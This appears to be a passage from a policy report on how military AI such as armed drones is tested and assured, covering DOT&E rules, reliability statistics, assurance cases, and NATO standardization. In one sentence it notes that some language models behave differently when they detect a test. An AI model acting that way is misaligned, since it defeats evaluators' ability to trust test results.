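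The manual also requires testers to examine whether operators can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. These results matter for oversight constraints because an abort command is of little use to someone who does not notice a problem. They also depend on the crew, because American operators with 200 hours of training may catch errors that another country's conscripts would miss.

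Several of the manual's documentation rules would help an outside reader. A *data card* records where a dataset came from and how people labelled it. A *model card* gives a model's intended uses, limits and measured performance. Testers must advise on contract terms that give them access to training data and trained models. They must also support monitoring once the system is in use, including automatic alerts, timely detection of *drift* (a change in incoming data that makes old results less relevant), and ways to disengage the system or restore an earlier version.

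The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which includes large language models. DOT&E intends to add both when test procedures mature, and the guidebook leaves fuller treatment of them to later editions. The manual therefore doesn't cover the models at the centre of the Anthropic dispute, some of which can behave differently when they detect a test. It still requires testers to assess AI against the five ethical principles that the January 2026 strategy dropped. DOT&E plans to overhaul its manuals, so a buyer should note which edition governed any report it receives.

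### How many clean runs are enough

If testers repeatedly cut the drone's link and it returns home every time, the number of successful tests limits the reliability they can claim.

Let R be the probability that the return works on any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is R × R × … × R, or Rⁿ. Let C be the confidence the testers want, such as 95%. They can claim a reliability of at least R if a drone that only just reached R would produce a spotless record no more than 1 − C of the time:

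Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of runs is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

To show 90% reliability at 95% confidence, testers need 29 runs without a failure. For 99% they need 299, since n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, and for 99.9% they need 2,995. Each extra nine takes about ten times as many runs, so a requirement can look modest but be impractical to test.

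The 95% means that a drone with a reliability of 99% or lower would pass this test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the drone is at least 99% reliable.

The formula applies only when nothing fails. With one failure, the testers need 473 runs to support the same claim. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new system and the count should start again. Dropping the failed run from the record would make the final figure meaningless.

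Three assumptions hold the calculation up:

- **The runs are independent.** Suppose testers fly ten times a day for 30 days, and the day's weather decides whether the return works. They have 300 flights but only about 30 independent results, which support a claim of about 90%.
- **The system stays the same.** Runs on last month's software count towards this month's only if nothing relevant changed.
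- **The test conditions resemble those of use.** The calculation gives no protection against a type of jamming that nobody tried.

DOT&E accepts that live testing of every combat scenario is not feasible, and simulation can supply thousands of runs cheaply. But simulated runs are reliable only if the simulator is accurate, so testers have to compare its predictions with real flights.

### Two American trials

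Real trials often break these assumptions. In December 2021, Defense One reported on a test described by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. Testers first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the second set of data, the program was right only about 25% of the time, yet its confidence was around 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

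The target was still a missile, but the viewing angle, the number of missiles and the sensor had all changed. A buyer planning to use the program from overhead would have learned almost nothing from many good results at the oblique angle. The false confidence also matters for oversight, because an operator who trusted the program's confidence rating would have approved many wrong targets.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, illustrates the problem of testing a system that changes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in April 2024 that teams had flown it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. AI agents flew the aircraft in close-range mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could switch the AI off. DARPA said the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. Officials did not reveal which aircraft won.

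That was a notable engineering result but thin statistical evidence. If all 21 flights had been clean runs of one fixed system, they would have shown a reliability of about 87% at 95% confidence. But the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the trial. A foreign air force could learn from the trial that such an aircraft can fly safely with a pilot ready to take over, but it could not derive a failure rate for any particular version of the software.

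### Weighing foreign test runs

Suppose the drone's seller hands over records of 300 clean returns over flat desert, and the buyer will fly over mountains. The buyer can count each desert run as a fraction of a run at home, which uses the seller's evidence while allowing for the difference in terrain. Statisticians do this with a power prior, which raises the probability of the old results to a power between 0 and 1. With a weight of one quarter, the probability of 300 clean returns, R³⁰⁰, becomes R⁷⁵, so the buyer has the equivalent of 75 clean runs. The reliability shown at 95% confidence is then 0.05^(1/75), or about 96%, instead of about 99%.

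| Weight on each foreign run | Equivalent home runs | Reliability shown at 95% confidence | Clean home runs still needed to show 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 99.0% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 150 | 98.0% | 149 |
| 1/4 | 75 | 96.1% | 224 |
| 1/10 | 30 | 90.5% | 269 |

After the drop from 99% to 96%, the evidence cannot rule out losing about 39 drones in 1,000 link losses, up from about 10. The buyer still needs 75 fewer flights than if it had started from nothing.

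The buyer's operational test authority should choose the weight. The seller would like a weight of one, and the buyer's own procurement office may want the same if it is behind schedule. A domestic manufacturer with a rival drone would prefer zero. The testers should fix the weight before they see the results, because otherwise it is easy to pick whichever weight produces a 99%. They should also record their reasons, and for that they need the seller to supply the terrain, weather, jamming and software version for each run.

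Even a carefully chosen weight only makes foreign runs count for less. It does not correct them if they misrepresent the buyer's conditions. If mountains block the signals that the drone uses to find its way home, no number of desert flights will reveal the problem. The buyer should therefore fly some runs of its own, whatever the weight. If the drone failed to return one time in ten, 30 mountain flights would give the buyer about a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. Joint trials, such as those of the AUKUS partners, can also help by letting both sides see the same runs.

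Allies that want the United States to accept their test results face a problem that the American services have not solved among themselves. According to Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, each service sets its own thresholds for evidence, including sample sizes, statistical methods and hostile test scenarios. One service's certification of a model carries no formal weight with another. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force tool that predicts engine faults, for example, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. The services also label data differently, so one may have to reformat its data before it can test another's model. Courtney, a Navy officer, considers common data and model cards the most valuable fix.

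### What retraining does to old results

Retraining changes the numbers inside a model, and the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. According to the Department of Defense manual, even training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. A test report on version 4 is therefore only indirect evidence about version 5, even if the developer changed only a batch of training images.

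Frequent updates increase the amount of testing needed, and the January 2026 strategy encourages them with its 30-day target for new models. Showing 99% reliability again for each monthly version would take about ten runs a day without a failure, and showing 99.9% would take about a hundred. Software authorisation alone routinely takes the services three to six months, according to Courtney.

A buyer can keep using some of the old evidence if it checks what changed. If the return-to-base routine is separate, hand-written code, the 299 flights may still count after the target recogniser is replaced. Testers would still have to check that the new model does not feed the routine bad data or take up computing power it needs. For the recogniser itself, the buyer can give old results less weight, as it would foreign ones, and rerun a fixed set of earlier tests to see whether anything has got worse.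 It should also keep a copy of the tested version in case it needs to go back.

The manual requires programme managers to set criteria for when a fielded system needs new tests. A foreign buyer could have the same criteria written into the sales contract.

### Who is left to do the testing

Independent test results require independent testers, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. In May 2025 Hegseth told DOT&E to drop any work that the law did not require. His memo cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

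The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 list. If all 30 posts were assigned to this oversight, each person would cover nearly six programmes. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

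They also warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, a danger that Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) led with. This should worry a foreign buyer more than a bad report, because the buyer can discount a bad report or refuse the weapon but cannot see a fault that nobody recorded.

Fast-track programmes get less scrutiny. Defense News reported that, as of February 2026, DOT&E's list included only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires elsewhere. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that these programmes fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate. By May 2026, the office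 had not delivered a report that Congress wanted on how the reorganisation had affected testing.

Access to test records can be interrupted. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO asked whether the department should have its own repository instead of relying on one that a contractor manages. An ally with a right to see American test data would depend on the same contractor.

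Hegseth has also treated testing as an obstacle. In January 2026 he told an audience at SpaceX that barriers in data sharing, test and evaluation and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", and that the department was "blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Congress requires operational testing of major programmes by law, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it. The 2024 manual's rules on withheld data and model cards are departmental policy, so they look easier to waive.

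The Pentagon has reasonable grounds for changing how it tests, because late tests find faults when they are expensive to fix, and separate contractor, developmental and operational trials can repeat one another. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating test policies, including involving testers earlier and getting more input from users, and the department fully agreed with seven. DOT&E now wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between the three kinds of test and to use data from a system's whole life.

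Pooling test results could help a buyer by giving it more flights to judge from. Three hundred flights by the contractor, the developmental testers and the operational testers might together support a claim that none of them could support alone. But the pool mixes flights by the company that profits from the sale with flights by people who have no stake in it. Before accepting a pooled figure, the buyer should ask who flew each flight so that it can weigh the two groups separately.

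The office responsible for AI guidance is also thinly staffed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. The department's Responsible AI Division, whose job includes assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts at that time, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

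Outsiders now have less idea whom to ask. The 2024 manual makes the Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for guidance on testing AI. That office became the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "AI". The office's website now names only two officials, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

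### The test methods ordered under NSPM-11

Common test methods would make it easier to compare results across agencies and, potentially, across borders. NSPM-11 ordered the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to produce standard methods for testing AI by 3 October 2026. The methods were to include ways to check that a system meets requirements and to maintain high-security systems over time.

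No such methods appear to be public as of early December 2026, but officials may still have met the deadline. The White House required them to submit the methods for review by two presidential advisers, "at appropriate classification levels", with publication to follow only "where appropriate". The memorandum also called for a roadmap that includes an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

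The order gives allies no right to see the methods or use the range. Governments with close intelligence ties to Washington may get classified versions through existing channels, but there is no public sign of such an arrangement. A state that buys American equipment without those ties would have to negotiate access as part of the sale. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the memorandum, says that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it", and a foreign ministry without the test methods lacks those means.

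Congress has ordered related work that might prove more open. According to Courtney, the 2026 defence authorisation act required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. If the framework is public, allies could design their own trials to match it. In the meantime they can work from the 2024 manual and the 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, which the department released without restriction. These documents give allies much of the American procedure for older kinds of AI but almost nothing for language models.

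## How responsible AI toolkits and assurance cases record that evidence

A test report describes one trial, but the official who clears a weapon needs to see how the trials, reviews and design decisions fit together. A *responsible AI toolkit* is a set of questions, assessments and templates that turns ethical principles into steps for a project team. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Either could help the drone's foreign buyer by showing which dangers the seller looked for as well as which trials went well.

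### How the Pentagon's toolkit works

The US Department of Defense (DoD) launched its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023, according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO introduces toolkit for AI ethical compliance* (2023). The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) built it as a website with a questionnaire, called the SHIELD assessment, and a catalogue of software and templates. Brooks wrote in *The DoD’s Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* that the catalogue had more than 70 items.

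The questionnaire follows a project from first idea to retirement, though a team can join at any stage. If the drone's makers used all of DoD's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the record would grow like this:

1. At intake, the team looks up lessons from earlier projects, lists the laws and policies that apply, and writes down what the drone is for.
2. At the ideation stage, it assesses risks and writes *statements of concern*, which are short descriptions of problems to track, each with an estimated impact and likelihood. One might be "The drone could fire at a target that no operator has confirmed." DoD also asks whether there is a procedure for when the system's actions need human approval.
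3. At the assessment stage, every concern and every remedy gets a way of measuring it and a benchmark for success or failure.
4. During development or purchase, the team agrees with its suppliers who is accountable if something goes wrong. It also budgets for audits, monitoring and retraining.
5. During testing, it checks how well the drone copes with faults and disruption, and updates the documents.
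6. Before deployment, it tests the drone on the hardware that troops will use, trains the crews and sets up a way to report failures and trace their causes.
7. In use, it monitors the drone, retrains the software, plans for retirement and records lessons for the next project.

The statements of concern connect these stages, because the team returns to them as results come in. DoD's *Examples of statements of concern* includes the concern that the system might disclose sensitive personal data. It suggests measuring this with software that monitors whether anyone could re-identify the people in the data, and its suggested remedies include encryption.

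The team should settle questions labeled "gate" before moving to the next stage. Projects often have to supply the thresholds themselves. The department planned to add suggested benchmarks later, along with a tool for assigning accountability for the gates.

### Who signs the record and who can read it

The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. A team could still submit its answers as proof in a binding review, because Directive 3000.09 requires weapon projects to show plans for following the department's ethical principles. The senior officials would be approving the weapon, but nobody outside the project has to approve the answers.

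For each item, the team names one person who does the work and one who is accountable for it. According to Brooks, the accountable person gives final approval. One person can hold several roles, and the department also recommends the toolkit to teams of one, where the person who writes an answer may be the only one to approve it.

Outsiders can read the toolkit's questions but not a team's answers. DoD explained in its instructions that the original website stored nothing, so a team's only copy was the file it saved to its own machine. By September 2025, users of the renamed site, DoD's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit*, could open accounts and share a workspace with colleagues. When Brooks described the project, a dashboard for senior leaders to compare risks across programmes was still in development.

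The saved file is easy to send to an ally, and Brooks listed assurance cases shared with partners among the toolkit's aims. NATO has its own version of the toolkit. But a foreign buyer has no right to see the file unless the sales contract grants it.

### Whether the toolkit is still in use

The department was still promoting the toolkit eight months after the January 2026 strategy recast "responsible AI". A September 2026 copy of CDAO's *Responsible AI* page links to the toolkit and to a generative AI version that the office launched in December 2024. The page's text is identical to that of a December 2025 copy, so it still says that the department deploys no AI unless it is aligned with the ethical principles that the January strategy dropped.

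There is less evidence that the toolkit is being maintained. Its most recent datable change is the rebranding from "Responsible" to "Reliable", which had happened by September 2025. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the responsible AI office behind the toolkit began building clearer test processes this spring, but then lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. According to a notice on the trade site Soldier Systems, the CDAO said it was moving its public resources to a new website when it became the Super Intelligence Office in November. It is unclear whether the toolkit moved too.

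The toolkit probably still exists as a website without much active development, and there is no public count of the projects that use it. Losing it would matter because the binding rules are limited. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's software-buying route explicitly covers AI testing only when programmes add separate CDAO guidance, because the core rules omit some of the detail. An ally that has borrowed questions from the American toolkit should keep its own copy.

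### Britain's duties and the European white paper

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is an order to the ministry's own staff. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It covers all defence projects that include AI, except low-risk uses such as ordinary office software.

Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. That part's executive board must send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. That official, or in exceptional cases a minister, decides on the gravest risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee, and the part of the ministry running the project handles moderate and minor ones.

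The weak point of this ladder is that a project's place on it depends on its *residual* risk, the risk left if all safeguards are in place and "working as intended". A team that trusted the drone's confirmation step could rate the remaining risk as moderate and avoid the senior committee, even though the committee ought to examine whether that step works. The ministry singles out AI in weapons for special attention, but a referral to its AI policy unit depends on the same kind of risk judgement.

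The evidence rules are more demanding than the American questionnaire. Teams must define the operating envelope and show that the system meets its performance targets within it, with more confidence where failure would be worse. They must keep separate data for an independent verification team. They must also demonstrate safe behaviour outside the envelope, and test both old and new behaviour after an update. If a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, they must halt it safely.

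Teams that cannot meet a JSP 936 requirement may adapt it after assessing the risk. The directive recommends independent ethics assurance but does not require it, even for large or risky projects. The ministry's cover note calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the directive in June 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including whether the evidence and argument are adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that the duty to monitor AI in service has not yet been written into specific contract terms.

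JSP 936 also covers AI that crosses borders. When Britain uses foreign AI, the responsible officer *must* be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the evidence includes a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain exports AI, the officer *should* be satisfied, as far as possible, that the buyer will use it in line with that policy. The import rule could make foreign suppliers write down evidence they otherwise would not. The export rule is much weaker and gives Britain no way to check the buyer's conduct after the sale.

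The European Defence Agency, which helps EU defence ministries cooperate, took a softer approach in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a 106-page white paper written by a working group. EU defence ministries approved it in December 2024, but it creates no duties, so each ministry decides whether and how to apply it. One annex collects example frameworks and toolkits. Another, *AI use cases for defence*, attaches requirements with reference codes to sample military uses. In one of these uses, operators need a clear view of the AI's status so that they understand the decisions they are taking. Two ministries could cite the same code in a joint contract, which would give them shared wording and possibly the start of a shared procedure.

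| | US toolkit | JSP 936 | European white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Voluntary | Compulsory for ministry staff, with room to adapt | None |
| Independence of review | Self-assessment; the team names its own approvers | Approval rises with risk; independent ethics assurance recommended | Left to each ministry |
| Evidence | Answers, measures and benchmarks, mostly of the team's choosing | Tests inside and outside the envelope, independent data, annual statements | Suggested requirements for sample uses |
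| Publication | Questions public; answers stay with the team | Part 1 public; Part 2, the detailed guidance, withheld | White paper and annexes public |

Britain's is the strongest of the three on paper. Outsiders can also see some of its oversight, since the UK Ministry of Defence has published minutes of its ethics panel and a progress report from its responsible AI officers, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They still can't see the risk-assessment toolkit in Part 2, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams. A foreign ministry can copy the British duties, but it would have to write its own method for rating risk.

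### An assurance case for the drone

A toolkit prompts a team to look for problems, whereas an assurance case has to prove one main claim, which it splits into smaller claims that evidence can support. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to a computer model of British airspace, also includes the context, assumptions and reasons behind the argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the evidence for US defence AI, from the origin of training data to security tests, around such claims and keeping the claims up to date while the systems are in service.

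For the drone, the main claim could be "The drone never fires at a target its operator has not confirmed." The context would specify the software version, the ground station, the crews and the operating envelope. The claim would rest on four sub-claims. The test numbers below are invented, and the last column comes from the formula for clean runs in the previous section.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Failure rate the tests cannot rule out, at 95% confidence |
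|---|---|---|
| Software: the weapon stays locked without a valid confirmation | Independent review of the firing code; 2,995 simulated attempts to fire without confirmation, all refused | 0.1% |
| Interface: the operator can see which target a confirmation covers and cannot confirm by accident | 299 trials with several vehicles on screen and no wrong selection | 1% |
| Training: crews leave the confirmation step on and check the target first | Course records; 200 observed exercises without a breach | 1.5% |
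| Link loss: without a link, the drone accepts no new target and flies home | 299 flights in which testers cut the link and the drone returned | 1% |

If the main claim can fail only when one of the sub-claims fails, its failure rate is at most the sum of theirs. That gives 0.1 + 1 + 1.5 + 1, or 3.6%. The case therefore supports "at least 96.4% of strikes", not "never". Even this figure is less certain than the individual limits, because each limit has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong and the confidence that all four hold at once could be as low as 80%. More software tests would barely reduce the 3.6%, because most of it comes from the crews, the interface and the link.

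The sum also assumes, wrongly, that the four sub-claims cover every way the main claim could fail. Testers cut the link only while the drone was still searching, never between an operator confirming a target and the drone firing.

Suppose the drone needs 20 seconds to reach its firing position. The operator confirms a truck, the link drops, and the image recogniser switches to another truck nearby. The software still holds a valid confirmation, so it unlocks the weapon, and the drone hits a truck that nobody approved. The 3.6% does not include this failure.

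Engineers call a doubt of this kind a *defeater*, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about characterising and managing them. A reviewer could find this one by asking what happens when the conditions in two of the sub-claims occur together, then checking whether that combination has been tested. If it hasn't, the reviewer should ask for flights with a second vehicle nearby and the link cut inside those 20 seconds. If the recogniser switched on one flight in 20, then 59 flights would give a 95% chance of seeing a switch at least once.

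The simplest fix is to cancel the confirmation whenever the link drops. The force would then lose some legitimate strikes, and an enemy could protect its trucks by jamming the link. The alternative is to let a confirmed strike continue, as the 2012 American directive allowed, but then the team has to prove that the drone keeps to the same target. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes the same tension. In classical safety engineering, a system stops when it leaves its tested conditions, but armed forces may need it to keep going. JSP 936 calls for careful thought about this choice and leaves it to the project.

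A buyer would learn more from this case than from 299 successful returns, but would need skilled people to read it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that objective criteria for judging such a case are hard to find, so two auditors may disagree about the same one. It also discusses hiding the internals of some modules to protect a supplier's secrets. For the drone, the hidden part might well be the image recogniser, where the fault lies.

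### Paperwork or safety

The main criticism of all these records is that they reward people for filling them in. In a case from before military AI, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had become essentially a paperwork exercise, because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

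Teams can also make a record look better without improving the system. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, found that leaving out disputed questions raised the reported accuracy. It also found that 37 British and EU documents on assurance call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The Pentagon's toolkit has the same weakness because it lets teams choose their own benchmarks, including ones they know their systems will pass.

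Defenders of these records reply that writing the argument down shows what is missing. The drone case supports them, since a reviewer could spot the untested 20 seconds only because the link trials and the firing rule appeared side by side. But a team could answer every question in the American toolkit without noticing that gap, because its general questions on failure modes don't cover those 20 seconds. Exposing a gap also helps only if the reviewer has time to look, does not work for the project, and can send the case back. The American toolkit requires none of this. JSP 936 comes closer because a senior official or committee can refuse a risky project, but only if the team's own rating sends the project to them.

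Little research examines whether toolkits change projects. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications and found that most evaluations focused on whether a tool was usable, with much less attention to its effect on how people build AI. In early trials reported in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), outside reviewers using its framework identified risks, but this does not show that the developers fixed them. A published toolkit is also weak evidence of practice, since Pentagon projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines.

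The benefit probably depends more on the reviewer than on the form. A ministry could easily test this by planting a known gap, such as the untested 20 seconds, in a sample assurance case and counting how many of its reviewers find it. The result would help an ally decide whether to accept that ministry's assurance cases.

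## NATO's route from shared principles to a common standard

If every defence ministry writes its assurance cases in its own way, allies have to learn how to read each partner's. A common NATO standard could spare the 32 member states that work. The alliance agreed principles for military AI in 2021, and these are public. It set up a board in 2022 to put them into practice and promised a certification standard by the end of 2023, but the standard has not appeared.

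### Six principles and a review board

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, which covers the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, comes closest to an oversight constraint.

Apart from lawfulness, NATO's six principles closely match the five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The American wording probably spread to the whole alliance in under two years. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy dropped that wording, but NATO still listed all six principles on its website in mid-2026.

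The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has one nominee from each ally, who may come from government, universities, industry or civil society. NATO tasked it with building trust, producing toolkits and a certification standard, and serving as a forum where allies compare practice. Under its founding text, the board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

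The board's work creates duties only for the "NATO Enterprise", meaning the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies. Leaders of AI projects there must periodically assess themselves against the six principles and comply with the certification standard once it exists. Allies may use the same tools, but their national forces have no such duty. NATO's own bodies have very few weapons, and nearly all the armed drones and missiles in the alliance belong to national forces.

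### The certification standard that has not appeared

The board started work on the standard on 7 February 2023. NATO (2023) described it as "user-friendly" and said it would include quality controls. NATO intended it to help industries and institutions across the alliance check new AI projects against international law and NATO's values.

The NATO standard was to be a *process standard*, which sets out how a team should work and leaves the system's performance to other tests. For the drone that must return home when it loses its radio link, such a standard might require the team to test the return, keep records and name someone to act on failures, but it would not require 299 returns without a failure. A certificate would show a foreign buyer that the seller had followed a sensible procedure, and the buyer would still need the test results.

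There is no public sign that the board finished the standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by a NATO headquarters adviser, lists the alliance's policy milestones up to May 2024 and does not include the standard. The slides also list technology outpacing the development of rules and standards as a main challenge, which is a likely cause of delay. The NATO Library's list of the alliance's AI news records the start of the work in February 2023 but no completion by July 2024.

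The board may have issued a standard internally. That would help NATO's own project leaders, but companies could not design products to meet it without being able to read it, and helping industry was one of the stated aims.

### What followed in 2024 and 2025

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, largely because of generative AI. The official summary calls it vital to use such technologies "as soon as possible", where applicable. *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (Breaking Defense, 2024) reported that the summary gave few details and that NATO had not released the full document when its leaders met in Washington that month.

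The revision also includes a plan for shared testing, which may be its most useful part for a foreign buyer because a common test site or method would let several allies learn from the same runs. However, the plan does not oblige allies to share their results or accept anyone else's, and it is unclear how many joint tests have followed.

NATO's most concrete later text is its Data Quality Framework, a public version of which it approved in August 2025 (NATO, 2025). The framework has measurable indicators for data, including accuracy, completeness and timeliness. Two allies could use these indicators to compare the images used to train their target recognisers. The framework links data management to the six principles but does not cover who approves a strike.

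### The toolkit written with the Pentagon

NATO also has a version of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit. Matthew Johnson, who then ran responsible AI at the Pentagon, told a conference in autumn 2024 that his team had "co-developed" it with the alliance. They adapted the American version to NATO's principles, data rules and stages for managing a system from design to retirement. Johnson confirmed afterwards that the NATO version was not public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*.

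Johnson hoped that the shared toolkit would lead to mutual recognition. If an ally certified a model through its own process, and that process matched the American one, the Pentagon might not need to repeat the work. The plan was sensible, but the Pentagon's responsible AI office has since lost staff, and the department's strategy has dropped the principles that the two sides had matched. The NATO version may still be in use, but there is no public record of anyone accepting a certificate because of it.

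| Text or tool | Date | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Six principles | October 2021 | Published |
| Review board's founding text | 2022 | Published |
| Project self-assessments | Periodic | No published results |
| Certification standard | Promised for end of 2023 | Nothing |
| Revised AI strategy | July 2024 | Official summary |
| NATO version of the US toolkit | By autumn 2024 | Its existence, from a Pentagon official |
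| Data Quality Framework | August 2025 | Public version |

### How a NATO standard is made

The certification standard was the board's own project. NATO's regular way of agreeing common practice is the standardization agreement, or STANAG. NATO (2022) sets out the procedure in a directive on producing standards. Suppose an ally wanted a rule that any strike system on a shared network must hold fire until an operator has confirmed the target. Under the 2022 edition, the proposal would go through these steps:

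1. **Proposal.** Any interested party can propose a standard, explaining the need, the effect on interoperability, the suggested solution and the urgency. A summit or the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, can also order one. In that case allies have already accepted the need and can't reject it.
2. **Task.** Allies say whether they agree with the proposal and have people to work on it. A senior committee then gives a working group its instructions, and decides what level of ratification the standard will need.
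3. **Drafting.** The group has to look first for an outside standard to adopt, then for a NATO one to modify, then for a civil standards body to write one with. It writes a new standard only if all three fail. The detailed rules go into this standard, and the STANAG is a covering document in which allies agree to implement it.
4. **Ratification.** Each ally studies the cost, the equipment and the training involved. It can ratify and implement now, or ratify and implement later, and in both cases with or without reservations. It can also decline to ratify, or not take part.
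5. **Promulgation.** If the ratifications are sufficient and nobody has objected, NATO's standardization office asks allies for consent. Ten working days of silence count as agreement.
6. **Implementation.** Allies put the standard into their doctrine, training or purchasing, and report on it through an electronic system.

Ratification does not have to be unanimous, but an objection returns the draft to the committee, which can allow more time, ask for a rewrite or drop the project. If the committee does nothing for six months, the standardization office issues a warning, and after another six months the office withdraws the draft. An ally that disliked the confirmation rule could therefore object and, if the committee did not act, see the draft withdrawn after a year.

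An ally can ratify a rule with a reservation that removes most of its effect. It might ratify the confirmation rule but exclude the defence of its ships, where it would most want automatic fire. Another might promise to implement the rule from 2032. Both would count among the ratifying states. Allies can also change their positions at any time, so a count of ratifications may be out of date soon after NATO publishes it.

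The committees monitor implementation through allies' own reports and can "encourage" allies to do more, but the procedure includes no inspections or penalties. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* notes that nations try to implement standards according to their own priorities and the timeline of each capability. The directive suggests that allies ask themselves, among other questions, whether they apply a standard only in multinational operations and exercises. An ally could therefore confirm every strike when it fights alongside others but not when it fights alone.

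NATO's top operational commander runs an evaluation programme that judges whether units can carry out their missions, and NATO describes STANAGs as essential to that programme. If the confirmation rule were a STANAG, evaluators from outside a drone crew's chain of command could check whether the crew followed it. Neither the American toolkit nor JSP 936 can guarantee that kind of outside check. Rival states would still have no access to the evaluations.

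### Whether an oversight constraint has taken this route

No AI oversight constraint appears to have become a STANAG. The closest standards are those for remotely piloted aircraft, such as the airworthiness code with its part on the command link. But that code was written for aircraft with human pilots on the ground, not for software that chooses targets.

It is hard to be certain which NATO standards contain rules on military AI, because some standards are classified and titles reveal little. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes a catalogue of NATO standards that includes, for example, guidance on choosing ship hulls. A reader could search such a list for "artificial intelligence" and still miss an approval rule inside a standard on air defence.

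NATO's categories partly explain the gap. A STANAG must meet an interoperability requirement, so whoever proposes the confirmation rule has to show that allied forces cannot work together properly without it. That test suits the rule poorly. The rule is meant to keep a person in charge, and two drones can exchange target data even if only one of them needs a human decision.

NATO also issues standardization recommendations (STANRECs), which are voluntary and meant for useful practices unrelated to interoperability. They cover only equipment. A checklist for documenting training data might qualify, but a rule about which officer approves a strike concerns operations, so it has to qualify as a STANAG or stay outside the system.

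### Interoperability as pressure to conform

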